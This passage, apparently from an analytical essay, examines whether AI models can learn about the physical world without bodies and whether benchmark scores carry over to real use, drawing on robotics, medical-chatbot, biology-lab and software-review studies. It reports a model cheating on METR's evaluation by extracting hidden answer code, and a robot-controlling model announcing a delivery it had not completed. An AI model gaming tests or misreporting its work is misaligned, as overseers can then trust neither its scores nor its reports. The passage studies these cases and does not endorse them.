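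The reply also depends on having an integrator. A tax office or a hospital can check a list of assumptions, and an existing regulator can require them to do so. Someone who downloads a model and uses it at home has no such duty. McDermid and colleagues suggest that national AI regulators concentrate on direct uses like this and leave sectors such as shipping to their existing authorities. A regulator can study direct use in general but can't check each person's assumptions, so the developer has to make the model safe for people who will never read the list.

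### Three questions to ask

Anyone who hears that a model "is" accurate, honest or safe, with no mention of a setting, can ask three questions.

The size of the interaction effect should be compared with the difference that matters to the decision. With two models and two settings, the ranking reverses only if the interaction is larger than the original lead, as it was for P and Q in case 2. A buyer can therefore ignore a much larger interaction when choosing between models that are 30 points apart than between models that are 2 points apart.

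A finding that deployment context has little effect is good evidence only for the range of settings in which the effect was measured. That range includes the length of time observed, the kinds of users, the tools the model can operate and the other systems it deals with. Someone who had watched the two rooms for three hours would have excellent evidence that the wall hardly matters, and would still be wrong about the end of the week. Similarly, a small effect across four similar offices is weak evidence about a fifth that lets the model send out refunds.

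The assumptions should be checked by a particular person or organisation that knows what they are, can find out when one fails, and has the authority to stop using the system. The tax office can't rely on callers to notice mistakes, since most people who ring a tax helpline do so because they don't know the answer.

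## What AI systems have learned about the physical world without a body

Language models have learned nearly everything they know from text and pictures, so researchers can use them to partly measure how much error comes from learning without a body. Researchers can ask a model how strongly people experience a flower by smell, or have it steer a robot, and compare the results with people's. These tests bear mainly on the learning claim, that a system can acquire abilities without a body.

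The five positions lead to different expectations about what models can learn without a body. Bostrom's thesis implies no prediction, since it is about which minds are possible. Chalmers denied that all thought requires senses but expected a mind without them to have only a partial grasp of red or walking, so he would expect models to know more about justice than about jumping. Dreyfus would expect them to fail at ordinary household tasks. Most enactivists could accept either result, because their main claim is that nothing matters to the model. Suchman and Hutchins would expect a model's success with a robot to depend heavily on the instruments and controls. Critics who stress social position would expect models to know the world as it appears to the people who write most about it. If separation is a working simplification, leaving out the body should hurt performance a little in some tasks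 and a lot in others.

### Rating words by sense and movement

Psychologists have asked thousands of people to rate words, using questions such as how much they experience a flower by smelling it or by moving their torso. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, put these questions to four models from 2023 and compared their ratings with people's for about 4,442 words. Of the 18 questions, six concerned senses, five concerned movements of parts of the body, and seven concerned qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or large a thing is. When the models responded that they had no body, the researchers asked how strongly human beings experience each thing. The test therefore measures knowledge of human experience, and a model could pass it without having any experience itself.

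The main measure was a rank correlation, which compares the order in which two raters place the words. It is 1 if the orders are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. If no words tie, the formula for n words is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a word's two ranks. Suppose that people rank four words for smell as coffee, rose, carpet, justice, and a model swaps the first two. Two words are each one place out, so Σd² = 2 and ρ = 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. Only the order counts, so a model that rates every word two points too high can still score 1.

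The table shows the number of questions on which Xu and colleagues found no good evidence that a model agreed with individual people less than those people agreed with one another.

| Model | Other qualities (of 7) | Senses (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

This is roughly the pattern Chalmers would expect, but the standard is not very high. Individual people have quirks, so a model that gives ratings close to the average opinion can agree with each person better than people agree with each other. GPT-4 did this for sight, touch and movements of the hand and arm. The boundary between bodily and other qualities is also less sharp than it looks in the table. GPT-4's correlation with people's average ratings was 0.66 for the hand and arm and 0.64 for how exciting a word is.

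Comparing each rating separately can miss how the senses combine. Pasta and roses both smell, but people think of pasta as more like noodles than like roses. Xu and colleagues therefore treated each word's ratings as a point in space, measured the distance between every pair of words, and correlated the models' distances with people's. OpenAI's models matched people almost as well on the senses as on the other qualities, but much less well on movement. Google's models did about equally badly on the senses and movement.

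Movement may be hard to learn about without moving, or people may write about it less. Hardly anyone describes what their torso does when they sit down. The ratings don't show which explanation is right.

Training on images as well as text helped. GPT-4 and Gemini learned from both, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM learned from text alone. The newer models tended to improve most on qualities that people's ratings link closely to sight, including how easy something is to imagine and how it feels to touch. The strength of that link accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but only about 26% from PaLM to Gemini. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, but a general improvement alone would not explain why the gains were greatest for qualities linked to sight.

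An earlier experiment suggests that models learn some features from pictures more easily than others. In *Do Multimodal Large Language Models and Humans Ground Language Similarly?*, Jones, Bergen and Trott (2024) adapted a test in which people read that someone hammered a nail into a wall and then see a picture of a nail. People tend to respond faster if the nail is horizontal, although the sentence does not mention its direction. The researchers tested whether ImageBind, a model that had learned from text, images, sounds and other data, would match sentences to the right pictures or sounds. It did so for shape (an eagle in the sky has its wings spread) and colour (coffee with milk is brown), but not for direction, size or loudness.

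Size and loudness in these examples depended on distance. A baby crying in the next crib sounds louder than one down the hall. ImageBind may have learned what things look like without learning how they appear from a particular place, though the experiment doesn't establish this. Psychologists disagree about whether people need to picture a scene to understand a sentence describing it. If the picture is only a by-product of understanding, a model could do without it.

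### Colour without sight

People blind from birth can learn a lot about a sense they have never had. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which people born with little or no sight responded to colour concepts much as sighted people do. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults*, Kim and colleagues (2021) found that blind adults were less likely than sighted adults to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs are red. But both groups thought two bananas were more likely than two cars to share a colour, and they gave similar explanations. Conversation seems better at teaching people why things have their colours than which colours they have.

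Blind people, however, have bodies and can draw on touch and other senses. Their knowledge of colour shows that a person can make up for one missing sense, but it doesn't show that a system could do without any. A model that learns only from text has no senses to draw on, but it has far more text than a person does. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need about 20,000 years to read as much as GPT-3 learned from. Even where text can replace experience, then, today's models need an enormous amount of text.

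### What comes to mind

A model may be able to identify the emotion people connect with a word but not mention it when explaining the word. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) repeated two experiments in which people write down what an abstract word brings to mind. For "art", someone might think of a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or the idea of creativity. In the first experiment, 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4, listed four properties for each of 293 nouns. Another model sorted the answers into sensation and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and associations with other words.

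The researchers compared the results using Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line. The correlation for emotions is high if the model tends to list emotions for the same words as people do. In an invented example, emotions make up 60% of what people list for "grief", 30% for "holiday" and none for "theory", while a model's figures are 0%, 30% and 60%. Both average 30%, but the correlation is −1 because the model lists more emotions for the words where people list fewer.

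In the first experiment, the best model's correlation with people averaged about 0.37 across the four kinds of property. Two separate groups of people would be expected to correlate at about 0.97. The models relied more than people on associations between words, and listed fewer emotions and inner states. In the second experiment, which used 236 abstract words and different categories, the best model's correlation with people was about 0.33, and the expected correlation between two groups of people was about 0.91.

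The human figures measure agreement between groups, and one person's list would match a group's average less closely. But the models' answers were much more like one another than like people's answers, so random variation cannot explain the whole gap. Translation might explain some of it in the first experiment, because the words came from a German study and the models were given them in English. Chlapanis and colleagues report no translation in the second experiment, where the gap was nearly as large.

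The models did much better when the question named the quality. Asked to rate 751 nouns on 14 qualities, such as colour, emotion and morality, the best model scored about 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. Larger models gave better ratings but were not reliably better at listing properties as people do. Two small models also had internal features that tracked some of these qualities. When a feature connected with social life was artificially strengthened, the model listed more social properties. Models therefore seem to have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do unless something prompts them to.

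This difference does not necessarily make models less capable. Someone who thinks of a courtroom when she hears "justice" may be as good a judge as someone who remembers being cheated as a child. There is no single correct list of associations, so a low correlation shows only that models differ from people. To show that the difference reduces ability, researchers would need a task on which it causes failure. For example, a model that otherwise plans a widow's tax appointments well might schedule one for the morning of her husband's funeral.

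Chlapanis and colleagues think larger models and more training on text are unlikely to close the gap. The gap may also exist because developers train assistants to explain words as a reference book would. Testing the same models before and after that training would show how much of the gap it causes.

### Learning from other people's ratings

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to make a model's ratings more like people's without giving it new senses. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4o mini on people's ratings of 2,358 words for six senses and five parts of the body, then tested it on 1,572 other words. They measured how far apart the ratings placed pairs of words. After training, the correlation between the model's distances and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724.

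The test words were new, so the model had not just memorised the answers. Training on English ratings also raised its score on Dutch words from 0.125 to 0.641. Training another copy of the model only on Dutch ratings of the senses raised its score for movement on English words from 0.105 to 0.345.

The model had no body, but the people who supplied the ratings did. The result is therefore strong evidence that a system can learn what people report about bodily experience, and weaker evidence that it can learn whatever else people gain from that experience. Part of what the model learned may also have been how people use the rating scale. Before training, its ranking of words for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, which is so low that the model may have been answering a different question from the one people had in mind.

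Wu and colleagues trained a third copy on multiple-choice questions about the senses. Its ratings improved little, and not at all on five of the eleven qualities. The researchers conclude that what a model learns in one format transfers poorly to another. But this copy learned from only 800 questions, while the one that learned from English ratings had 25,938 examples, so the amount of training may explain part of the difference. It would be more useful to test whether training on ratings helps a model answer questions or do anything else with what it has learned.

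### People and models at the same controls

Robots are a harder test, because a model has to use what it knows to get something done. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could bring someone butter with a small wheeled robot. The models chose actions such as driving a certain distance, taking a photograph, going to a point on a map or sending a message, but did not control the motors. Six models each tried every task five times. Three people who didn't know the building or the tasks steered the same robot through a web page, with the same tools.

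The table shows the success rates of Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini ER 1.5, and the best of the six models on each task. Google DeepMind had trained Gemini ER 1.5 further to reason about physical surroundings.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the packages | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Identify the bag with the butter | 40 | 40 | 80 | 100 |
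| Notice that the user has moved | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Wait until the user takes the butter | 20 | 0 | 20 | 67 |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40 | 20 | 60 | 100 |
| Complete the whole errand | 40 | 0 | 40 | 100 |
| Average | 40 | 27 | 40 | 95 |

People and models used the same robot, so its body cannot explain this gap. People did better because of what they brought to the task, including a lifetime of walking around buildings and dealing with other people. The comparison shows that connecting a model to a robot is not enough to match human performance, but not which part of a person's past the model lacks.

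Many failures had little to do with movement. Grok 4 announced that it had delivered the butter and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could have replied. Like Dreyfus's waiter, a person at the controls sees what matters without being told, and so knows that a delivery isn't finished until somebody takes the butter. But Claude Opus 4.1 once told the user that it would leave after he had taken the butter, and then waited. As with the lists of properties, at least one model could do the right thing but seldom did. An explicit instruction to wait for confirmation might raise the score considerably.

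Models also lacked information about the body they were controlling. In early trials, one model steered the robot down some stairs, and avoided stairs only after the researchers told it that the robot had wheels. On the route-planning task, models repeatedly chose points in a straight line towards the target, even through walls. Sharrock and colleagues think Claude Opus 4.1's 60% score on that task was mostly luck.

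Google DeepMind's extra training doesn't seem to have helped, but the evidence is thin. Gemini ER 1.5, the specialised model, succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 12. The specialised model may also have been built from a smaller, faster version of Gemini, in which case the comparison mixes the effects of training and size. All the scores are for 2025 models, and newer ones may do better.

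### One model with different controls

Anthropic tested later models on a wider range of robots, mostly in simulation. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested the same models with several kinds of control. A model might set the forces in a robot's joints, write a program to control the robot, or direct a separate controller that could already make the robot move. The study varied the scaffold S for each model M in the notation B = f(M, S, C).

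How the models controlled a robot greatly affected their success. One set of tasks used a robot arm in a simulated kitchen for jobs such as putting a plate on a stove. When models specified every movement of the gripper with seven numbers, the best succeeded 5.5% of the time and some never succeeded. All of them did much better when they supervised MolmoAct, a controller that turns camera images and an instruction into arm movements. On familiar tasks, though, MolmoAct did better alone, because the models often overruled its good suggestions.

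The ranking of models also changed. Claude Mythos Preview was worse than the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 at supervising the controller on familiar tasks, because it too often overruled a controller that was good at them. On three new tasks that the controller could not do alone, Mythos Preview was the only model that succeeded in a substantial share of attempts, and its readiness to overrule the controller may have helped. The best supervisor thus depended on the controller, which is consistent with Suchman's and Hutchins's work.

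A little extra information sometimes helped models more than an extra picture. Berman and colleagues gave models a cursor they could place on the camera image to find out what was there and how far away it was. On ten of the kitchen tasks, the cursor raised Mythos Preview's success rate from 6% to 32%. For a four-legged robot with its own walking controller, a compass reading improved every model's navigation, while coloured depth maps had little effect or made it slightly worse. People sense which way they have turned partly through the inner ear and the feel of their own steps, and a compass can replace some of that bodily information with a single number.

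The low scores for direct control are weaker evidence about the importance of having a body than they seem, because the study reports no scores for people. People don't move their own arms by specifying seven numbers, so they might do badly at these controls as well. The models are also too slow to control a legged robot in real time. The robot needs about 83 commands a second and the models produce one every few seconds, so the researchers paused the simulation while each model chose its next move.

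Another experiment tested whether models improve with practice. A model saw a map of an L-shaped corridor and had to plan every movement in advance, without a camera. Models usually did badly at first and improved after practice runs. Mythos Preview needed just one. On a longer and harder course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed any trial, even after twenty practice runs. But practice here meant adding a record of earlier attempts to the model's input. The model's weights didn't change, as a child's brain does when she learns to ride a bicycle. The failure on the harder course is therefore poor evidence about what longer practice that changes the weights could achieve.

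The models also had trouble in real surroundings. None of them managed to walk the four-legged robot round a loop of office corridors using its camera. One model, asked to find a table, headed for the table's reflection in a glass door.

### Body, data or practice

Robots trained on recordings of robot movement can handle objects much better than a chatbot can. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research organisation Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) found that robots in some warehouses pick up varied goods with over 99% reliability. The company Physical Intelligence reported 95% success at folding T-shirts and shorts, and 75% on harder items such as jeans. None of these robots has to keep itself alive, so these tasks don't require a living body.

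Varied data may also help robots cope with new places. One of Physical Intelligence's models, trained on data from about 104 homes, could tidy bedrooms in homes it had never seen. It did nearly as well as a model trained in the test homes, although it often failed on the first try. But Rivière and Denain found few such demonstrations. Physical Intelligence also showed a robot opening a lockbox and a door with keys, but showed it opening no other locks. Robots had done only parts of furniture assembly.

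These successes show that recordings of physical action help, but the recordings usually came from real robots, so we can't tell whether what mattered was the data, the chance to act and see what happened, or a physical body. Christov-Moore and colleagues expected agents with vulnerable bodies to adapt better, but these results don't test that.

A 1963 experiment by Richard Held and Alan Hein suggests a way to separate data from practice. They harnessed kittens in pairs, so that one walked around a small drum while the other rode in a basket moved by the first one's walking. Both saw much the same things. When later lowered towards a surface, the kittens that had walked put out their paws normally, but those that had ridden did not. Seeing alone was not enough for the riders to develop this response, although they soon recovered once they could move around freely.

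Researchers could do something similar with five copies of one model. All five would have the same instruments and controls, and would finish by taking the same tests in homes none of them had seen. People would also take the tests, using the same controls.

| Copy | Extra training |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | Recordings of C's attempts in a simulation |
| C | Its own attempts with a simulated robot |
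| D | Recordings of E's attempts in real homes |
| E | Its own attempts with a real robot |

If B and D did much better than A, the original model lacked data. If C did much better than B, and E did much better than D, it lacked practice, because both copies in each pair would have learned from the same events, but only C and E would have chosen the actions. For example, scores of 40 for A, 70 for B and 73 for C would point mainly to data, while scores of 40, 45 and 73 would point mainly to practice.

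The effect of a physical body is harder to isolate. If D beat B, real homes probably provided better data than the simulation. If E's lead over D were also much larger than C's lead over B, acting in the physical world would have added something that neither the recordings nor simulated practice supplied. The cause might still be a fault in the simulation, which researchers could test by improving the simulation and seeing whether the difference shrank.

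No robot in this experiment would have a living body. To test the bolder prediction that having something to lose makes a system more capable, researchers could add a robot that had to find its own power and that nobody would repair.

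## Whether measured ability carries over to real use

Changing a robot's controls changed which model handled it best, and changing the setup can also change which model does best in tests without a robot. Researchers have tested one model with different scaffolds, and have compared how models do alone with how they do when people use them. How testers define success can change a score just as much, though the formula B = f(M, S, C) doesn't include it.

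### One model with two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games without instructions. A player must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score is higher when the player needs fewer actions compared with people who played the same games. ARC Prize, which runs the test, published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

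The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. OpenAI described the effect on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of its moves and some brief notes. When that record grew too long, the harness dropped the oldest part. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations instead of cutting off their beginnings.

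ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, which control how much the model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 61.5 |

Going from low to maximum effort added 45.2 points with the Standard harness and 0.6 with the other. The effect of effort therefore depended on the harness, although Astra had almost no room to improve with the second one. The 99.9% run also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the 62.7% run.

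ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare companies because every model gets the same minimal interface. The other score measures how well a model does with memory features designed by its own developer. OpenAI recommends relying on tests with those features because its products, ChatGPT and Codex, use them. OpenAI benefits from the higher scores, but someone who wants to know how Astra will do in Codex also has good reason to prefer those tests.

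The same interface may affect some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to keep their private reasoning, so losing it may lower their scores more than those of a model that writes fuller notes. ARC Prize plans to report results from both harnesses, which could show whether the ranking of companies depends on which harness is used.

Many people compared scores from different harnesses. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, the technology news site TNW acknowledged that its own launch coverage had set Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the Standard harness. About 55 of those 92 points separate the two models with the Standard harness, and the other 37 come from changing Astra's harness. (The split might differ if one changed Sol's harness first.)

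Both harnesses were tested on games with fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize says these games do not represent the complexity of the real world. The comparison therefore shows how much S can matter but provides little evidence about C.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when ordinary people use a model to deal with a medical problem. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best course of action in each, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

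The researchers randomly assigned 1,298 adults in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a chatbot running on a different model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service's. Each person answered for one or two scenarios, giving 600 answers per group.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times theirs.

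The table shows the models' own results, as percentages of cases.

| Model | Named a relevant condition, alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right action, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7 | 65.7 | 64.7 |
| Llama 3 | 99.2 | 67.0 | 48.8 |
| Command R+ | 90.8 | 73.2 | 55.5 |

The first problem was that people often left out information the models needed. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the person's first message was incomplete, and only seven of those people mentioned more symptoms later. One person given the gallstones scenario never said where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two people given a brain haemorrhage scenario described their symptoms to GPT-4o in similar words. Both mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, but only one said that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o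 told that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second breakdown came after the models gave advice. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. People then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so they did little better than picking at random from the models' suggestions.

The scoring may account for part of the gap. An answer counted as correct if it included any relevant condition, which favored longer lists, and people's lists were short. But the same rule applied to the control group. The participants were also only imagining their symptoms, and someone in real pain might describe their symptoms better or worse.

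The models' scores when tested without users poorly predicted which chatbot would help people most. GPT-4o chose the right action 16 percentage points more often than Llama 3 when each worked alone, but people with either model did about as well as the control group. Command R+ was the worst at naming conditions when it worked alone but the most likely to mention a relevant one in conversation, though that lead may be due to chance.

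Bean and colleagues also found that two common kinds of test predicted these results poorly. One used medical exam questions about the same conditions. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while the people using it scored below 20%. The other test replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results varied much less. When they chose the right action 10 percentage points more often in one scenario than in another, real people did so only about 2 or 3 points more often. For naming conditions, the simulated and real results were unrelated. A tax office testing its helpline should therefore use real people rather than simulated callers.

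The trial ran from August to October 2024, and companies have since released much more capable models. Newer studies have tested some of these, but differently. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. In 52% of emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. It recognised strokes, but for a dangerous complication of diabetes it recommended an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours.

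Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera object that this test was too much like an exam in *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure* (2026). The system had to choose from four options, was restricted in using its own knowledge and could not ask questions. They tested five newer models, including GPT-5.2, and blame the format for the failures. If they are right, the exam format made the system look worse than it is. But researchers still need to observe real people using a current model to learn how it copes when someone forgets to mention a symptom.

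### Novices in a laboratory

A patient only has to describe symptoms and choose what to do, but laboratory work also requires manual skill. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in 2025, they worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use only the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Such models had outperformed experts on written tests of biology and laboratory troubleshooting.

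Four of the 77 people with models completed the three main tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without them (6.6%). So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

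Other results suggest a modest benefit. When Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks, they estimated that using a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. At 21 of the 22 steps they tracked, a larger share of the people with models had reached that point. The difference was clearest for growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. More than half of these novices therefore grew cells without a model, although Narayanan and Kapoor had named this as one of the hard parts of making a biological weapon.

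The models were less help with assembling DNA, where they often gave wrong sequences or recommended the wrong materials. Participants with models requested materials sooner than the others but were no more likely to request the right ones. An expert might have noticed the models' errors. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle cells or check whether they look healthy.

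People who used the models more were no more successful at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, those with models became less convinced that the models helped, while those without became more convinced that models would have helped. The second group's opinion resembles a forecast from benchmark scores, since neither is based on experience of using the models for this work.

### A company that wanted twice as much code

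In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company asked its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured by completed pull requests (proposed changes to shared code that colleagues normally review). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal et al., 2026) tracks 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3, or 2.09 times as many. To separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, relative to that of other developers in the same month. Their main estimate is that AI raised output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. About 12% came when a developer started using AI, and the rest came as the developer used it more. The size of the effect is uncertain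 because developers chose when to start. Different ways of calculating the average effect of adoption give increases from 14% to 42%.

AI raised output by 44% in collections of code that the company had started since 2022, but by 12% in older ones, an increase that could be due to chance. Since these are percentages, the difference isn't just a result of different starting levels of output. The newer code also used more modern technology, so its age may not be the cause. Still, a company with mostly old code shouldn't expect the gains that another company gets on new code, or that a model gets on short, self-contained test problems. He and colleagues mention an earlier trial in which experienced developers working on mature open-source projects were 19% slower with AI.

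The extra code had to go through review. The company's developers produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as before, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that a person commented on fell from 39% to 21%. The share that AI programs reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. This is an example of the ripple effect that Selbst and colleagues described, because using the tool changed how the people around it worked.

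Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, which is some evidence that quality didn't suddenly fall. The reversal rate would not reveal code that slowly becomes harder to maintain. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to completion, though they needed no more rounds of review. The effect may differ elsewhere, as *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (October 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds with AI-written code.

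### What counts as success

The research organisation METR summarises a model's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026, METR tried to measure this for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model often cheated (METR, 2026). In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways.

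| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

All three calculations used the same model and the same attempts. METR considers none of the results a robust measure of what the model can do. An employer who needs a working program would count cheating as failure, but a model that took a shortcut might have solved the task properly if no shortcut had been available. Leaving out the cheating attempts discards all the data on several of the long tasks, so that result is very uncertain.

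The choice of rule can also reverse a ranking. Suppose another model never cheats and has a horizon of 20 hours under all three rules. It would rank above GPT-5.6 Sol if cheating counts as failure and below it under the other two rules. METR believes that prompts and the wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, so changing the scaffold could also change how much the choice of rule matters.

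METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models at software and research tasks. METR based this on the model's scores on other benchmarks and on the long-term trend in AI progress. That reasoning works only if models that do well on one test tend to do well on others.

### Scores that rise together

They do move together to a large extent, which is the best evidence that a model's ability can be separated from the particular test. Epoch AI uses this regularity to combine scores on many benchmarks into a single number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The formula behind it is roughly

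expected score = σ(a(θ − d))

where θ is the model's general ability, d is the benchmark's difficulty, a is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with ability, and σ is the function that turned the difference between two answers' scores into a probability. As an invented example with a = 1, a model with θ = 2 should score 73% on a benchmark of difficulty 1 and 27% on one of difficulty 3. A model with θ = 3 should score 88% and 50%. The better model leads by 15 points on one and 23 on the other, but the same difference in ability explains both leads.

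Real scores follow this formula only approximately. If they followed it exactly, a better model would be better on every benchmark, and a single test would be enough to rank models. Researchers at Epoch have found a smaller second pattern, in which Anthropic's Claude models tend to be better at long tasks with tools, and worse at mathematics and images, than their general level would suggest.

New models also tend to improve in many areas at once. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* claims leading results in computer use, software engineering, cybersecurity and science, among other fields. The ranking of older and newer models can also stay the same when the test changes. When METR revised its tasks and testing software in January 2026, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The newer models stayed ahead of GPT-4, by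 a wider margin.

Agreement across model generations is weaker evidence of agreement among models of the same age. Taller schoolchildren tend to know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age, but a teacher can't tell which of two eight-year-olds knows more words from their heights. Similarly, a hospital can be fairly confident that a 2026 model will do better than a 2023 model, but a general index may not help it choose between two models released in the same month.

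The index is also made from benchmarks, so it shows that ability carries over from one test to another. Most benchmarks leave out forgetful patients and overloaded reviewers. If both reduce every model's results by the same amount, the index will still rank models correctly for real use. But in Bean and colleagues' trial, most of GPT-4o's lead over Llama 3 at choosing an action disappeared when people used the models.

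### Whether the gap shrinks

Better models may make up for some of the faults in a scaffold. The Standard harness cost Astra 80.5 points at low effort, compared with the Provider Adapter, but only 35.9 at maximum effort. More thinking partly replaced the missing memory. (The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since Astra lost less with no reasoning than with a little.)

Improving the model may help users less. A better medical chatbot could ask about symptoms that users leave out, which would fix the first breakdown in Bean and colleagues' trial. Suppose it mentioned a relevant condition in 95% of conversations instead of about 69%. In the trial, people's final answers included a relevant condition only about half as often as the models mentioned one. If that ratio held, people's answers would still include a relevant condition in only about 48% of cases.

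To do better, people would have to recognise good advice. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten laypeople rated three chatbots' answers to questions like those patients ask. The physicians saw clear differences between the chatbots, while the laypeople rated them all favourably. The ChatGPT answers that physicians considered more accurate and complete also tended to be harder for laypeople to understand. The groups were very small, but the results fit those of the larger trial.

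At the software company, a developer's output was 1.51 times its earlier level after three months of using AI and 1.99 times after nine. New models came out during that period, but He and colleagues could not separate the effect of the models from that of practice. When they added an imaginary model release in August 2025 to their analysis, it appeared to have as large an effect as the real releases.

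Faster writing also helps less and less if people have to review the result. Suppose a code change takes six hours to write and two to review. A model that halves the writing time reduces the total from eight hours to five, and one that cuts the writing time to a tenth reduces it to 2.6. The second model writes five times as fast as the first, but the whole job gets done less than twice as fast. The company could avoid this limit by leaving review to AI too, but then its code would depend on AI reviewers catching the mistakes that people used to catch.

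More capable models may also be harder to test. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness. If later models find more loopholes, researchers will be less sure of the test results they compare with real use.

Researchers could randomly give members of the public either an old model or a new one for the same medical scenarios. This would show whether the gap between how models perform alone and how people perform with them is closing. Testing the models alone would reveal little, because the 2024 models already named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, which leaves only about five points to gain. People using the models have room to improve by more than 60 points.

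## Whether trained values carry over from tests to deployment

METR could not measure GPT-5.6 Sol's ability reliably because the model often cheated. An employer would also want to know whether a model that cheats in tests will cheat at work. Developers train a model to behave well, test its behaviour, and then release it into settings that the tests only partly covered. Those tests are much more useful if a model's weights determine its values wherever it is used than if its conduct depends mainly on the setting.

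### A bad habit that spreads

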